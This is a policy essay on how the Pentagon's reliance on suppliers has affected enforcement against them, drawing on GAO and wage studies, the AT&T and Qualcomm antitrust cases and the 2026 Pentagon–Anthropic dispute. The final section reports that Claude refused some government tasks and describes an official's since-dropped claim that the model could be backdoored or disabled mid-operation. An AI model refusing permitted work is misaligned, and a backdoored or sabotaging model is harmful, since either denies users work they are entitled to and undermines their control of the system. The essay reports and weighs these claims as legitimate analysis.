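Defense contractors do get inspected and cited. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2019) found that safety inspectors had visited 106 of 192 selected contractors and cited 83. A later GAO review, summarized by HSToday, found that about 1 percent of all companies with Pentagon contracts had been cited for willful or repeated safety or pay violations in fiscal 2015 to 2019. Neither review could determine whether the violations happened on defense work. Without a comparable group of companies that don't sell to the Pentagon, the figures can't show whether defense contractors get favorable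 treatment.

*Government Contracting and Wage Compliance*, by Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, makes that comparison for wage law, and its results point in the opposite direction from those of the fraud research. The study used Labor Department records to measure wage theft, which includes unpaid overtime and pay below the minimum wage, at 346 publicly traded companies from 2001 to 2020. It tested whether companies that drew a larger share of their sales from federal contracts had fewer violations.

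The paper sorted companies into five groups by that share, and each step up was associated with penalties about 4.7 percent lower and about 8.1 percent fewer violations. (One sentence in the paper calls these increases, but the estimates are negative.) Before any adjustment, contractors had more violations than other companies, partly because they are larger. The relationship became negative after adjusting for size and other differences.

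Chircop and colleagues credit government audits with reducing the underpayment of workers. Contractors must keep payroll records, time cards and accounts that officials can check, and a company that improves those records finds it harder to underpay its workers. The effect was strongest among companies with weak internal controls, which had the most to gain from an outside check. Financial restatements also declined among contractors, which suggests that their record-keeping improved. Samuels (2018) similarly argues that government monitoring improves the financial information contractors give to the public.

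However, recorded violations may have declined either because contractors underpaid workers less often or because the Labor Department went easier on federal suppliers. The pattern among companies with weak controls and the fall in restatements suggest a real improvement, but they don't rule out gentler enforcement. The contracts also came from every part of the federal government, and most were probably for goods and services that other companies could supply. The study therefore supports the idea that a large customer can improve a supplier's conduct, but it doesn't test what happens when the customer can't switch suppliers.

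### From arms makers to AI labs

The fraud studies rank contractors by their government sales. Sales roughly indicate how much the Pentagon needs an aircraft or missile maker, but they are a poor measure of how much it needs a frontier lab, which could rank far below the top 100 contractors and still be harder to replace than many of them.

Low government revenue also makes leniency toward a lab harder to detect. In Karpoff and colleagues' data, an unranked company's losses were related to how much of its revenue came from the government. If an agency excluded a lab that earns almost nothing from government work, investors might barely react because the lab had lost an unimportant customer. It would be better to measure what the agency did with its contracts, as Heese and Pérez-Cavazos did.

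The Pentagon also has a stronger motive to punish fraud than most breaches of a safety rule, because fraud takes the Pentagon's own money. If agencies have been reluctant to exclude large companies that defrauded them, they have less reason to exclude a lab that endangers someone else.

Waivers for an AI lab would be harder to limit than Boeing's were. Each launch was a separate purchase, so the Air Force could give one to Boeing and the next to Lockheed. But staff at a military command may use a language model hundreds of times a day for many different tasks. A waiver for "critical" uses could easily expand to cover most of those tasks, unless another lab's model was already running on the same network.

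The inspection studies examine enforcement that is more like AI safety regulation, but the stakes were lower. An OSHA inspector can see an unguarded machine without the Pentagon's help, and fining the factory does not take an aircraft out of service. An AI regulator may need technical knowledge held by the lab or its military customer, and might want to block a model's release. OSHA's record is therefore a better guide to how a regulator would enforce reporting and testing duties than to whether it would withdraw a model from military use.

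The type of contract could also matter for labs. An executive order of April 30, 2026, required agencies to use fixed-price contracts by default and to justify any other kind in writing, according to Inside Government Contracts. If other regulators respond to contracts as OSHA did, a lab selling its model at a fixed price might attract less scrutiny. But once nearly every supplier has a fixed-price contract, regulators would have less reason to find one reassuring, because it would no longer distinguish one company from another.

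The improvement in wage compliance would be harder to reproduce with AI labs. According to the paper, it depended on officials' right to inspect payroll records, which also happened to reveal wage theft. An ordinary audit of a lab's invoices would reveal little about whether its model can help someone build a weapon or attack a network. To get a similar benefit, the government would need a contractual right to examine the model and its safety tests.

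## When the Pentagon opposed antitrust cases against the Bell telephone company and Qualcomm

The Pentagon gains less from a case that another agency brings on behalf of consumers or competitors than from punishing fraud against itself, and it may lose something if the remedy would change a supplier the military relies on. In at least three antitrust cases, the Pentagon asked prosecutors or a court to spare such a supplier. Two were against American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which ran most of the country's telephone service, and the third was against Qualcomm, which designs chips for mobile phones. The cases were about competition rather than safety, but in each of them the Pentagon tried to stop another agency from enforcing a general law, which fits the dependence view.

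### The 1949 suit and the 1956 decree

AT&T owned the local companies that served most of the country's telephones, the long-distance network that linked them, and Western Electric, which made their equipment. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Telephone Laboratories, which did the research. The group was called the Bell System.

The Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric on January 14, 1949, alleging that the local telephone companies bought from Western Electric without real competition. If Western Electric overcharged them, subscribers paid the difference, because regulators set telephone rates to cover the companies' costs. The department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric and Western Electric to be split into three competing manufacturers.

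The military valued the combination that the Justice Department wanted to end. Bell Labs and Western Electric had developed radar during the Second World War and were developing Nike, the Army's antiaircraft missile system. In May 1949, four months after the suit began, President Truman asked AT&T to take over Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that turns nuclear explosives into usable weapons. Western Electric ran it without profit from that November. Before accepting, AT&T's president pointed out to the Atomic Energy Commission that the Justice Department was suing to break up the arrangement that qualified the company for the job.

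In 1952 the Defense Department asked for the antitrust case against Bell to be postponed until the Korean War ended. In July 1953 the new defense secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell that separating Western Electric from the Bell System would break up the organization that critical defense projects depended on.

The parties settled on January 24, 1956, through a consent decree, a settlement that a court adopts as its own order. AT&T kept Western Electric intact. In return, it had to license its existing patents to most applicants without charge and its later patents at reasonable royalties. The decree also confined AT&T to regulated communications services and Western Electric largely to the kinds of equipment the Bell companies used. These limits did not apply to work for the federal government, so the companies could keep building missile systems and running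 Sandia.

Members of Congress suspected that AT&T had been treated too leniently. The House antitrust subcommittee held hearings on the company's relations with Western Electric and its patent licensing, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Consent Decree Program of the Department of Justice* (1958). The subcommittee released its findings on January 30, 1959, as the committee's *Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1959). The inquiry found that Wilson's letter to Brownell drew on a draft from AT&T, which meant that the attorney general had received the defendant's argument under a cabinet colleague's signature.

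It is unclear how much the letter mattered. Judge Greene wrote in the later AT&T case, *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), that the 1956 decree had rested "at least partly" on defense considerations. But Brownell had his own doubts about the suit, which he had inherited from the previous administration. A few weeks before Wilson wrote to him, he had told AT&T's general counsel that the company might look for concessions it could make without real injury. The Pentagon gave him a respectable reason to settle, but he might have settled anyway.

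### The 1974 suit and the Pentagon's study

The Justice Department sued AT&T again on November 20, 1974, according to the case file listed by the Online Archive of California. By then AT&T had competitors in long-distance service and in equipment, and the department accused it of using its local monopolies against them. A rival long-distance company could reach most customers only through Bell's local lines, so AT&T could hold it back by refusing a connection or providing a worse one.

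The AT&T antitrust trial opened in early 1981 before Judge Harold Greene. The military leased much of its communications from AT&T, including circuits for its nuclear forces. That spring Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the case and told senators that the AT&T network was the most important one serving the country's strategic forces.

His request should have gone to the attorney general, as Wilson's had, but the two most senior officials at the Justice Department had recused themselves because of conflicts of interest. History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* explains that this left the decision with William Baxter, the new head of the antitrust division, who reported to the White House on the case. Baxter, a Stanford law professor with firm views on the economics of monopoly, refused to drop the suit and vowed to "litigate it to the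 eyeballs", according to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with A T & T*, published nine months later.

The Pentagon then tried to persuade him with a study of how a breakup would affect national security. The Defense Communications Agency, which managed the military's circuits, conducted the study and concluded that the military needed the Bell System to remain a regulated monopoly, with one organization planning and running the network nationwide. It warned that separating local from long-distance service would cause substantial harm and said the Justice Department's lawyers did not understand how the network responded in an emergency.

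AT&T wanted to use the study in its defense, as the government's admission that its own case was misguided. Greene held a hearing on how the agency had produced it. AT&T staff had attended at least three meetings, handed over a box of materials and given their opinions on the likely effects of various kinds of breakup. The agency let AT&T, but no other private company, review the draft, and it did not approach any telecommunications company that favored a breakup. When the study was finished, the agency sent 43 copies to government offices and one to the Bell System. The Justice Department got its copy about a week later.

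Nobody at the agency seems to have been able to check AT&T's data. Its general counsel testified that, as a lawyer, he lacked the background to evaluate the technical parts, and that the agency had lacked its own information on how Bell planned the network. The only employee who claimed the necessary expertise was also a lawyer. The Pentagon therefore depended on AT&T for its understanding of the network as well as for the circuits.

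On August 20, 1981, Greene admitted the study into evidence but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one. He reasoned that the Pentagon had opposed a breakup since at least 1956 and would have said so without AT&T's help. But AT&T had supplied the engineering detail, and he thought the study was little more than a series of assertions without it.

He found nothing improper in AT&T's conduct, because the Pentagon had asked for its assistance. He was much harder on the Defense staff, who had given "direct cooperation" to a company the government was suing. Officials were free to disagree with the Justice Department, he wrote, but they could not help its opponent in court. Even the Pentagon's general counsel, William Taft, testified that the study should not have been sent to AT&T.

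### The breakup

Other members of the administration wanted to end the case. In the summer of 1981 Baxter asked the judge to suspend the trial for most of a year while Congress considered a telecommunications bill, but the judge refused. In September the judge denied AT&T's request to dismiss the suit and made clear that the government's evidence was strong. The parties settled on January 8, 1982.

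AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies, which were combined into seven regional ones. It kept the long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and was freed from most of the 1956 limits on the businesses it could enter. The settlement followed Baxter's theory that the problem was one company owning both a regulated monopoly and businesses that faced competition, because it could use the monopoly to handicap its rivals. Once the local companies had separate owners, they had no reason to favor AT&T over another long-distance company.

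More than 600 people and organizations commented on the settlement. The court issued its opinion on August 11, 1982, and the final decree on August 24, and the Supreme Court affirmed it on February 28, 1983, according to the record of *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1982) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The settlement, titled *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), was legally an amendment to the 1956 decree. The government had first asked a court to divide the Bell System in 1949.

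The settlement put local and long-distance service under different owners, which the Pentagon's study had warned against. But it also addressed the main worry behind that warning by requiring the local companies to maintain a central organization as a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The breakup did not take effect until January 1, 1984, which gave the military almost two years to prepare. In that time, the White House set up a committee of telecommunications executives to advise the president on emergency communications, and government and industry opened a joint center to coordinate repairs and urgent orders.

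After Bell was broken up, the Pentagon no longer had one company to plan, install and repair its circuits from end to end. Its staff had to deal with several companies and do more of the coordinating themselves. The military kept its telephone service in peacetime, but it is unknown whether the divided network would have survived a nuclear attack as well as the old one.

### Why the argument won once and lost once

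The Pentagon made much the same argument to Brownell and Baxter, with AT&T's help both times, but Brownell was already looking for a way out of his suit, while Baxter believed in his. The recusals also mattered, because a defense secretary can put a good deal of pressure on a fellow cabinet member, and in 1981 the attorney general was recused. Weinberger might well have got his way if the attorney general had been free to act. Two cabinet departments wanted the case dropped, and the president could still have ordered Baxter to drop it, but he did not.

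The remedies differed too. In 1949 the Justice Department wanted to split up Bell Labs and Western Electric, which together designed and built missile systems, at a time when no other company could easily have taken over the work. Baxter's 1982 settlement broke up the Bell System despite the Pentagon's objections, but it kept Bell Labs and Western Electric together under AT&T, which was what had mattered most to the Pentagon in 1953.

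AT&T's own decision to accept the breakup was at least as important. The company faced a judge who thought the evidence against it was strong, and it wanted to enter the computer business. Once it agreed, the Pentagon was defending an arrangement that AT&T itself had given up.

### Qualcomm and the May 2019 ruling

A different enforcer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought the Qualcomm case. Its commissioners decide for themselves whether to sue. Qualcomm sells modem chips, which connect phones to the cellular network, and licenses patents, including many that phone makers must use to comply with a cellular standard. The bodies that write those standards require patent holders to promise licenses on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, because otherwise the owner of one essential patent could hold up the whole industry.

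Qualcomm sold chips only to phone makers that had also licensed its patents, a policy known as "no license, no chips". According to the eventual appeals ruling, *FTC v. Qualcomm* (Callahan, 2020), it had more than 90 percent of the market for CDMA modem chips from 2006 to 2016 and at least 70 percent of the market for high-end 4G chips from 2011 to 2016. Few phone makers could do without its chips.

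The FTC sued in January 2017, arguing that Qualcomm used this hold over phone makers to charge more for its patents than they were worth. An example with invented numbers shows how that might hurt rival chipmakers. Suppose a phone maker would ordinarily pay $6 a phone for the patents but pays $10 because it needs Qualcomm's chips. It owes the extra $4 even on a phone that contains a rival's chip, so the rival has to charge less to make the sale. Qualcomm can cut its own chip price by $4 without losing anything, because it gets the $4 back as a royalty.

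Judge Lucy Koh agreed with the FTC on May 21, 2019. She issued an injunction ordering Qualcomm to stop making chip sales conditional on a license, to renegotiate licenses with customers without threatening their supply, and to license its essential patents to rival chipmakers. On July 3, she refused to suspend these orders while Qualcomm appealed.

### The security case for a stay

Qualcomm asked the appeals court for a partial stay, which would suspend parts of the injunction until the court decided the appeal. On July 16, the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law alongside the FTC, took Qualcomm's side. Its antitrust division, whose chief had resisted the Pentagon in 1981, was now presenting the Pentagon's views to a court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) is mostly about antitrust law,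 which the department clearly thought Koh had misread, but the department also attached sworn declarations from the Defense and Energy Departments.

Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, declared that Qualcomm was the only supplier on some classified projects and that military programs relied on its products. She was chiefly worried about 5G, the next generation of cellular technology, whose standards engineers were then settling. If Qualcomm had less money for research, she expected Chinese companies, including Huawei, to gain influence over those standards. She said Qualcomm's role in 5G would be "impossible to replace" in the short term. Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer, added that his department used Qualcomm chips in systems that protected its infrastructure, and he doubted that another American company could take Qualcomm's place.

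Lord also pointed out that the president had blocked a foreign takeover of Qualcomm for similar reasons. (She dated the order to March 2019, but it came in March 2018, and both the Justice Department's brief and the FTC's put the episode in that year.)

This claim differed from the one Wilson made in 1953. Koh had not ordered Qualcomm to stop supplying anyone or to split itself up, so no military program stood to lose a chip directly. The argument was that the injunction would reduce Qualcomm's licensing revenue and therefore its research spending, that the United States would then lose ground in 5G, and that the military would eventually have to rely on networks its rivals had shaped.

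Two days later, the *Opposition of the Federal Trade Commission to Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) disputed the first steps of that reasoning. It argued that nothing in the declarations connected this particular injunction with less research. Qualcomm could still charge market prices for its chips and fair royalties for its patents. From 2015 to 2017 it had spent $16.2 billion on research and paid out $25.63 billion in dividends and share buybacks, so it had money to draw on if royalties fell.

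The FTC was right about the declarations. Lord objected to measures that "inappropriately" limited Qualcomm, which assumes the point in dispute, and neither she nor Everett estimated how much revenue the company would lose. But the Justice Department also had a point, because revenue would probably have fallen. Koh had found the royalties unreasonably high, so her remedy could hardly have worked without lowering them, and patent licensing accounted for around two-thirds of Qualcomm's value. Still, nobody showed how much revenue would fall, or that the company would have cut research rather than dividends.

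The FTC also objected more broadly that if any loss of profit at Qualcomm endangered the country, no antitrust remedy against the company would be acceptable, which would in effect make it immune from antitrust law. The FTC argued that only Congress can grant such immunity, and that political channels exist for deciding to subsidize Qualcomm if the country needs to. Its lawyers also quoted a Justice Department official who, two months before the department's filing, had criticized the use of antitrust law to support "national champions" or "national security".

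### What the courts relied on

The Ninth Circuit granted the stay on August 23, 2019, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated*. Applying the usual test, the three judges considered whether Qualcomm had a fair prospect of winning, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and where the public interest lay. They seriously doubted that antitrust law required Qualcomm to license its rivals. They also found that without a stay, Qualcomm would have to rewrite contracts on a large scale and could not easily undo the changes if it won.

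The judges discussed security only when they weighed the public interest. They noted that the Defense and Energy Departments believed the injunction threatened national security, but they did not find that it did. They also did not adopt the Justice Department's argument that even a risk to security was reason enough for a stay.

The declarations probably also helped Qualcomm by taking away an advantage that the FTC would normally have had. When a government agency opposes a stay, courts usually treat its position and the public interest as the same thing. The Ninth Circuit declined to do so here because "the government itself is divided", with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Justice Department publicly disagreeing with the FTC. The judges had already cited the split between the FTC and the Justice Department as a sign that the legal question was doubtful.

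A different panel reversed Koh's decision on August 11, 2020, and threw out the injunction. Callahan's reasons all came from antitrust law. The panel held that Qualcomm had no duty to license its competitors, and that the remedy for any broken promises to the standards bodies lay in contract or tort law. Qualcomm charged the same royalties whichever company's chip a phone contained, so in the panel's view they did not handicap rival chipmakers. The panel also found that Qualcomm's exclusive deals with Apple had not shut competitors out of much of the market, and that Apple had ended them years before.

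The law firm Crowell & Moring's *No License, No Chips, No Problem* notes that the opinion never explicitly cites the Justice Department's briefs, though the firm thought the panel had silently endorsed the department's approach to patents. On this record, security concerns contributed to a stay that let Qualcomm keep its licensing terms for another year, but antitrust law decided the case. Because the panel reversed Koh's ruling on the law, it never had to decide how much the Pentagon's fears should limit the remedy.

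### Who could decide, and what the military stood to lose

| Case | Who could end it | What the remedy meant for the military | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1949 | The attorney general | Breaking up the team that built missile systems | AT&T kept Western Electric |
| AT&T, 1974 | Baxter, under the White House, with the judge's approval for a decree | Several telephone companies instead of one | Breakup, with a duty to coordinate in emergencies |
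| Qualcomm, 2017 | The FTC's commissioners, then the courts | No loss of products, but perhaps less research | Stay, then reversal on antitrust grounds |

The Pentagon could not end any of these cases itself, so its influence depended on who had the power to end them. It got its best result when it had to persuade one cabinet member who was open to the idea. In 2019 the president's appointees at the Justice Department agreed with the Pentagon but could not make the FTC drop its case, so they had to argue publicly before judges, where the FTC could respond. In 1981 a court hearing likewise exposed how much of the Pentagon's study came from AT&T. The House subcommittee investigated the 1953 letter only after the decree was in force.

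The 1982 settlement also suggests a third option for the regulator in the earlier worked example, who had to either exclude a supplier or spare it. Baxter's remedy kept AT&T working for the military throughout, allowed time for the change and required the new companies to cooperate in a crisis. Officials could similarly order an AI lab, for instance, to fix a model by a certain date while military users keep a restricted version. That works only if the restricted version is safe enough to use in the meantime.

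The Pentagon sometimes sides with antitrust enforcers against its suppliers. In 1998 it supported the Justice Department's suit to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, which would have left the Pentagon with fewer suppliers to choose from. The Pentagon becomes protective when a remedy threatens a company it already relies on and cannot quickly replace.

Wilson could point to projects that would suffer if Western Electric left the Bell System. Lord's argument required only that a company lead a foreign rival in an important technology and that the remedy cost it money. Almost any safety rule costs a frontier lab money, and a lab could make the same argument about competition with China even if it had never sold a model to the Pentagon.

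## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

In the telephone and chip cases, the Pentagon tried to protect a supplier from another agency. In 2026 it acted against one of its suppliers, Anthropic, whose model Claude it had built into its classified systems. Officials whose only concern was keeping a product they needed would have avoided this dispute.

### Claude's place in the military and its two limits

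American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon could also use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partner companies. Judge Rita Lin, who decided one of the two lawsuits over the dispute, recounted this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the Top Secret clearance that allowed the company to support classified projects. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

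Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the Pentagon than for commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and the monitoring software on Claude Gov could not block requests or report them to the company. Claude's training might still lead it to refuse some requests, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy if a commander ignored it.

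### From negotiation to designation

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a contract term letting the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put such a term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

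Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft language from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's limits unacceptable.

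Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors that had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The Act lets the government direct private companies to meet defense needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

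Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’*).

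Civilian agencies complied quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave military units 180 days to comply in a March 5 memo. The difference roughly reflects how much more the military relied on Claude.

### Why two courts heard the case

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3 under two laws. The first, Section 3252, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on military networks through foreign-made technology. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Challenges to FASCSA orders go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under Section 3252 start in a district court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, according to Clearinghouse's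 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the district court case, in California, it also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

The laws differ in whom they guard against. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, while FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

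| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocks the designation | April 8: judges refuse to pause it |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

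Lin's March injunction also suspended Trump's order to the agencies. But the FASCSA designation stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The war, with Iran, had begun within days of the dispute. No agency opposed the Pentagon's security claims in court, as the FTC had in the Qualcomm case.

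On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and made her injunction permanent. On September 3 Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as reported in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Lin's judgment had not affected the FASCSA designation, so his statement did not defy the court. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on September 25.

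Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

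Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the D.C. Circuit probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government was expected to appeal, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported in October that nothing further had happened. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic therefore remained in effect for contractors going into December.

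### One record, two readings

The two courts considered much the same facts. In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He described a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors.

Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. To update a model, the company must train a new one to replace it, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving it for use. The government eventually dropped the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

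The government's remaining reason was distrust of the company, based on Anthropic's conduct in the press and its criticism of the Pentagon's views. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and that this was illegal retaliation for its speech. She doubted that they feared sabotage at all. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

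In the D.C. Circuit, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found the Pentagon's concern reasonable. They read FASCSA to cover a supplier whose product might fail the military for any reason within the supplier's control, so they did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they relied on evidence that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and that the parties had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and thought FASCSA also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

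There was little evidence of actual trouble. The government most often cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. She also described what seems to be the same overseas operation. An unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question with a software vendor about Claude's use in it, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

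The courts also disagreed about the motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company publicly supported regulating AI. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that reading, since Anthropic could have avoided the penalty by signing. But the refusal does not explain why he tried to stop thousands of other companies from doing any business with Anthropic when he could have bought from someone else. On the evidence, the contract term probably started the dispute, and anger at the company made the penalty harsher.

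### How hard Claude was to replace

In February, Hegseth claimed that he had many other vendors. This was true of the Pentagon as a whole, which had contracts with four labs, but much less true of classified work. In May, Michael admitted that "we were single-threaded on one vendor", meaning Anthropic, and promised it would never happen again. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes him as explaining that integrating a model into classified systems takes more than running software on a public cloud.

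Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. A rival that began the same process on the day of Trump's order would have finished in late August 2027, a year after the phase-out was due to end. The other labs were further along, since they already had Pentagon contracts, but the six-month deadline was ambitious for any lab that still lacked cleared staff and approved systems.

The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The March memo's 180-day period ended on September 1, but by the time of the appeals ruling the Pentagon was working toward a September 30 deadline, as Mondaq noted. The extra month may be due to the litigation as much as to any technical difficulty.

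When Toh and Mullins wrote in October, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate substitute for Claude. On November 20, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied that it was not using the model for "war activities", supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer suggests that the most sensitive uses had stopped, but he did not rule out others or say how well the replacements worked.

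Pentagon suppliers had to find Claude in their own products. Earlier in the year the department had asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. Under FASCSA, however, contractors don't have to remove the products until a contracting officer directs them to in writing. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors might have to identify indirect uses as well. That could be difficult, because engineers may have used Claude to write software that contains no trace of it.

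The government showed its dependence more clearly in its response to Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and repairing security flaws in software. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, a month after the designation, briefed senior officials across the government and gave some agencies access. By mid-April, according to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so an agency under Hegseth was reportedly adopting a product from a company he had just declared a danger to Pentagon systems.

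Amodei also met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on Mythos. In May, Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" that officials were handling government-wide because of its cyber capabilities. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would seek such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the inconsistency because it considered the continuing work limited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought that description contradicted the facts.

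The public evidence does not show how heavily the NSA came to depend on Mythos or what it used the model for, but the case resembles the Air Force's treatment of Boeing. In both cases, officials kept the penalty in place and made exceptions for products they could not get elsewhere. The Air Force, however, granted Boeing formal waivers with stated reasons, while the NSA's use of Mythos became known through the press.

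### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove the president who commands it, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Katsas likewise wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

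The argument also has a practical side, because phrases such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" are imprecise and someone has to interpret them during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception. A commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to return a call. The problem would grow if every supplier set its own limits, because staff would have to track which tool they could use on which mission. The military also cannot easily verify what a supplier has built into a model. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that models are too large and opaque to evaluate the way the Pentagon evaluates hardware.

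Anthropic replied that it had never asked to command military operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. If the military wanted to build autonomous weapons, it could use another lab's model or develop its own, and he had offered to help with the transition. Anthropic also knows things about Claude that a general does not, such as the situations in which it fails. Refusing to approve Claude for unsafe uses does not amount to setting military policy, just as a truck maker does not set transport policy by refusing to certify its truck for twice the safe load.

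The company does not think a promise to obey the law settles the question of surveillance either. Legislators wrote many of today's rules when analysts needed weeks to assemble a detailed picture of one person's life. If a model can do the same for millions of people, a lawful-use term permits something legislators never considered. As for accountability, the Pentagon can stop buying from Anthropic. But if officials can label a company a security threat and drive away its other customers because it refused a contract term, the company has little freedom to decline government business.

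Both arguments accept that the Pentagon can leave and that Anthropic can refuse to sell. The dispute is harder to resolve while the military already depends on the product. A supplier's limits in practice restrict what the military can do with AI if its model is the only one on classified networks, but they are a drawback of one product if four models run there. The Pentagon's argument was therefore strongest early in 2026, and it weakens with every supplier that officials add.

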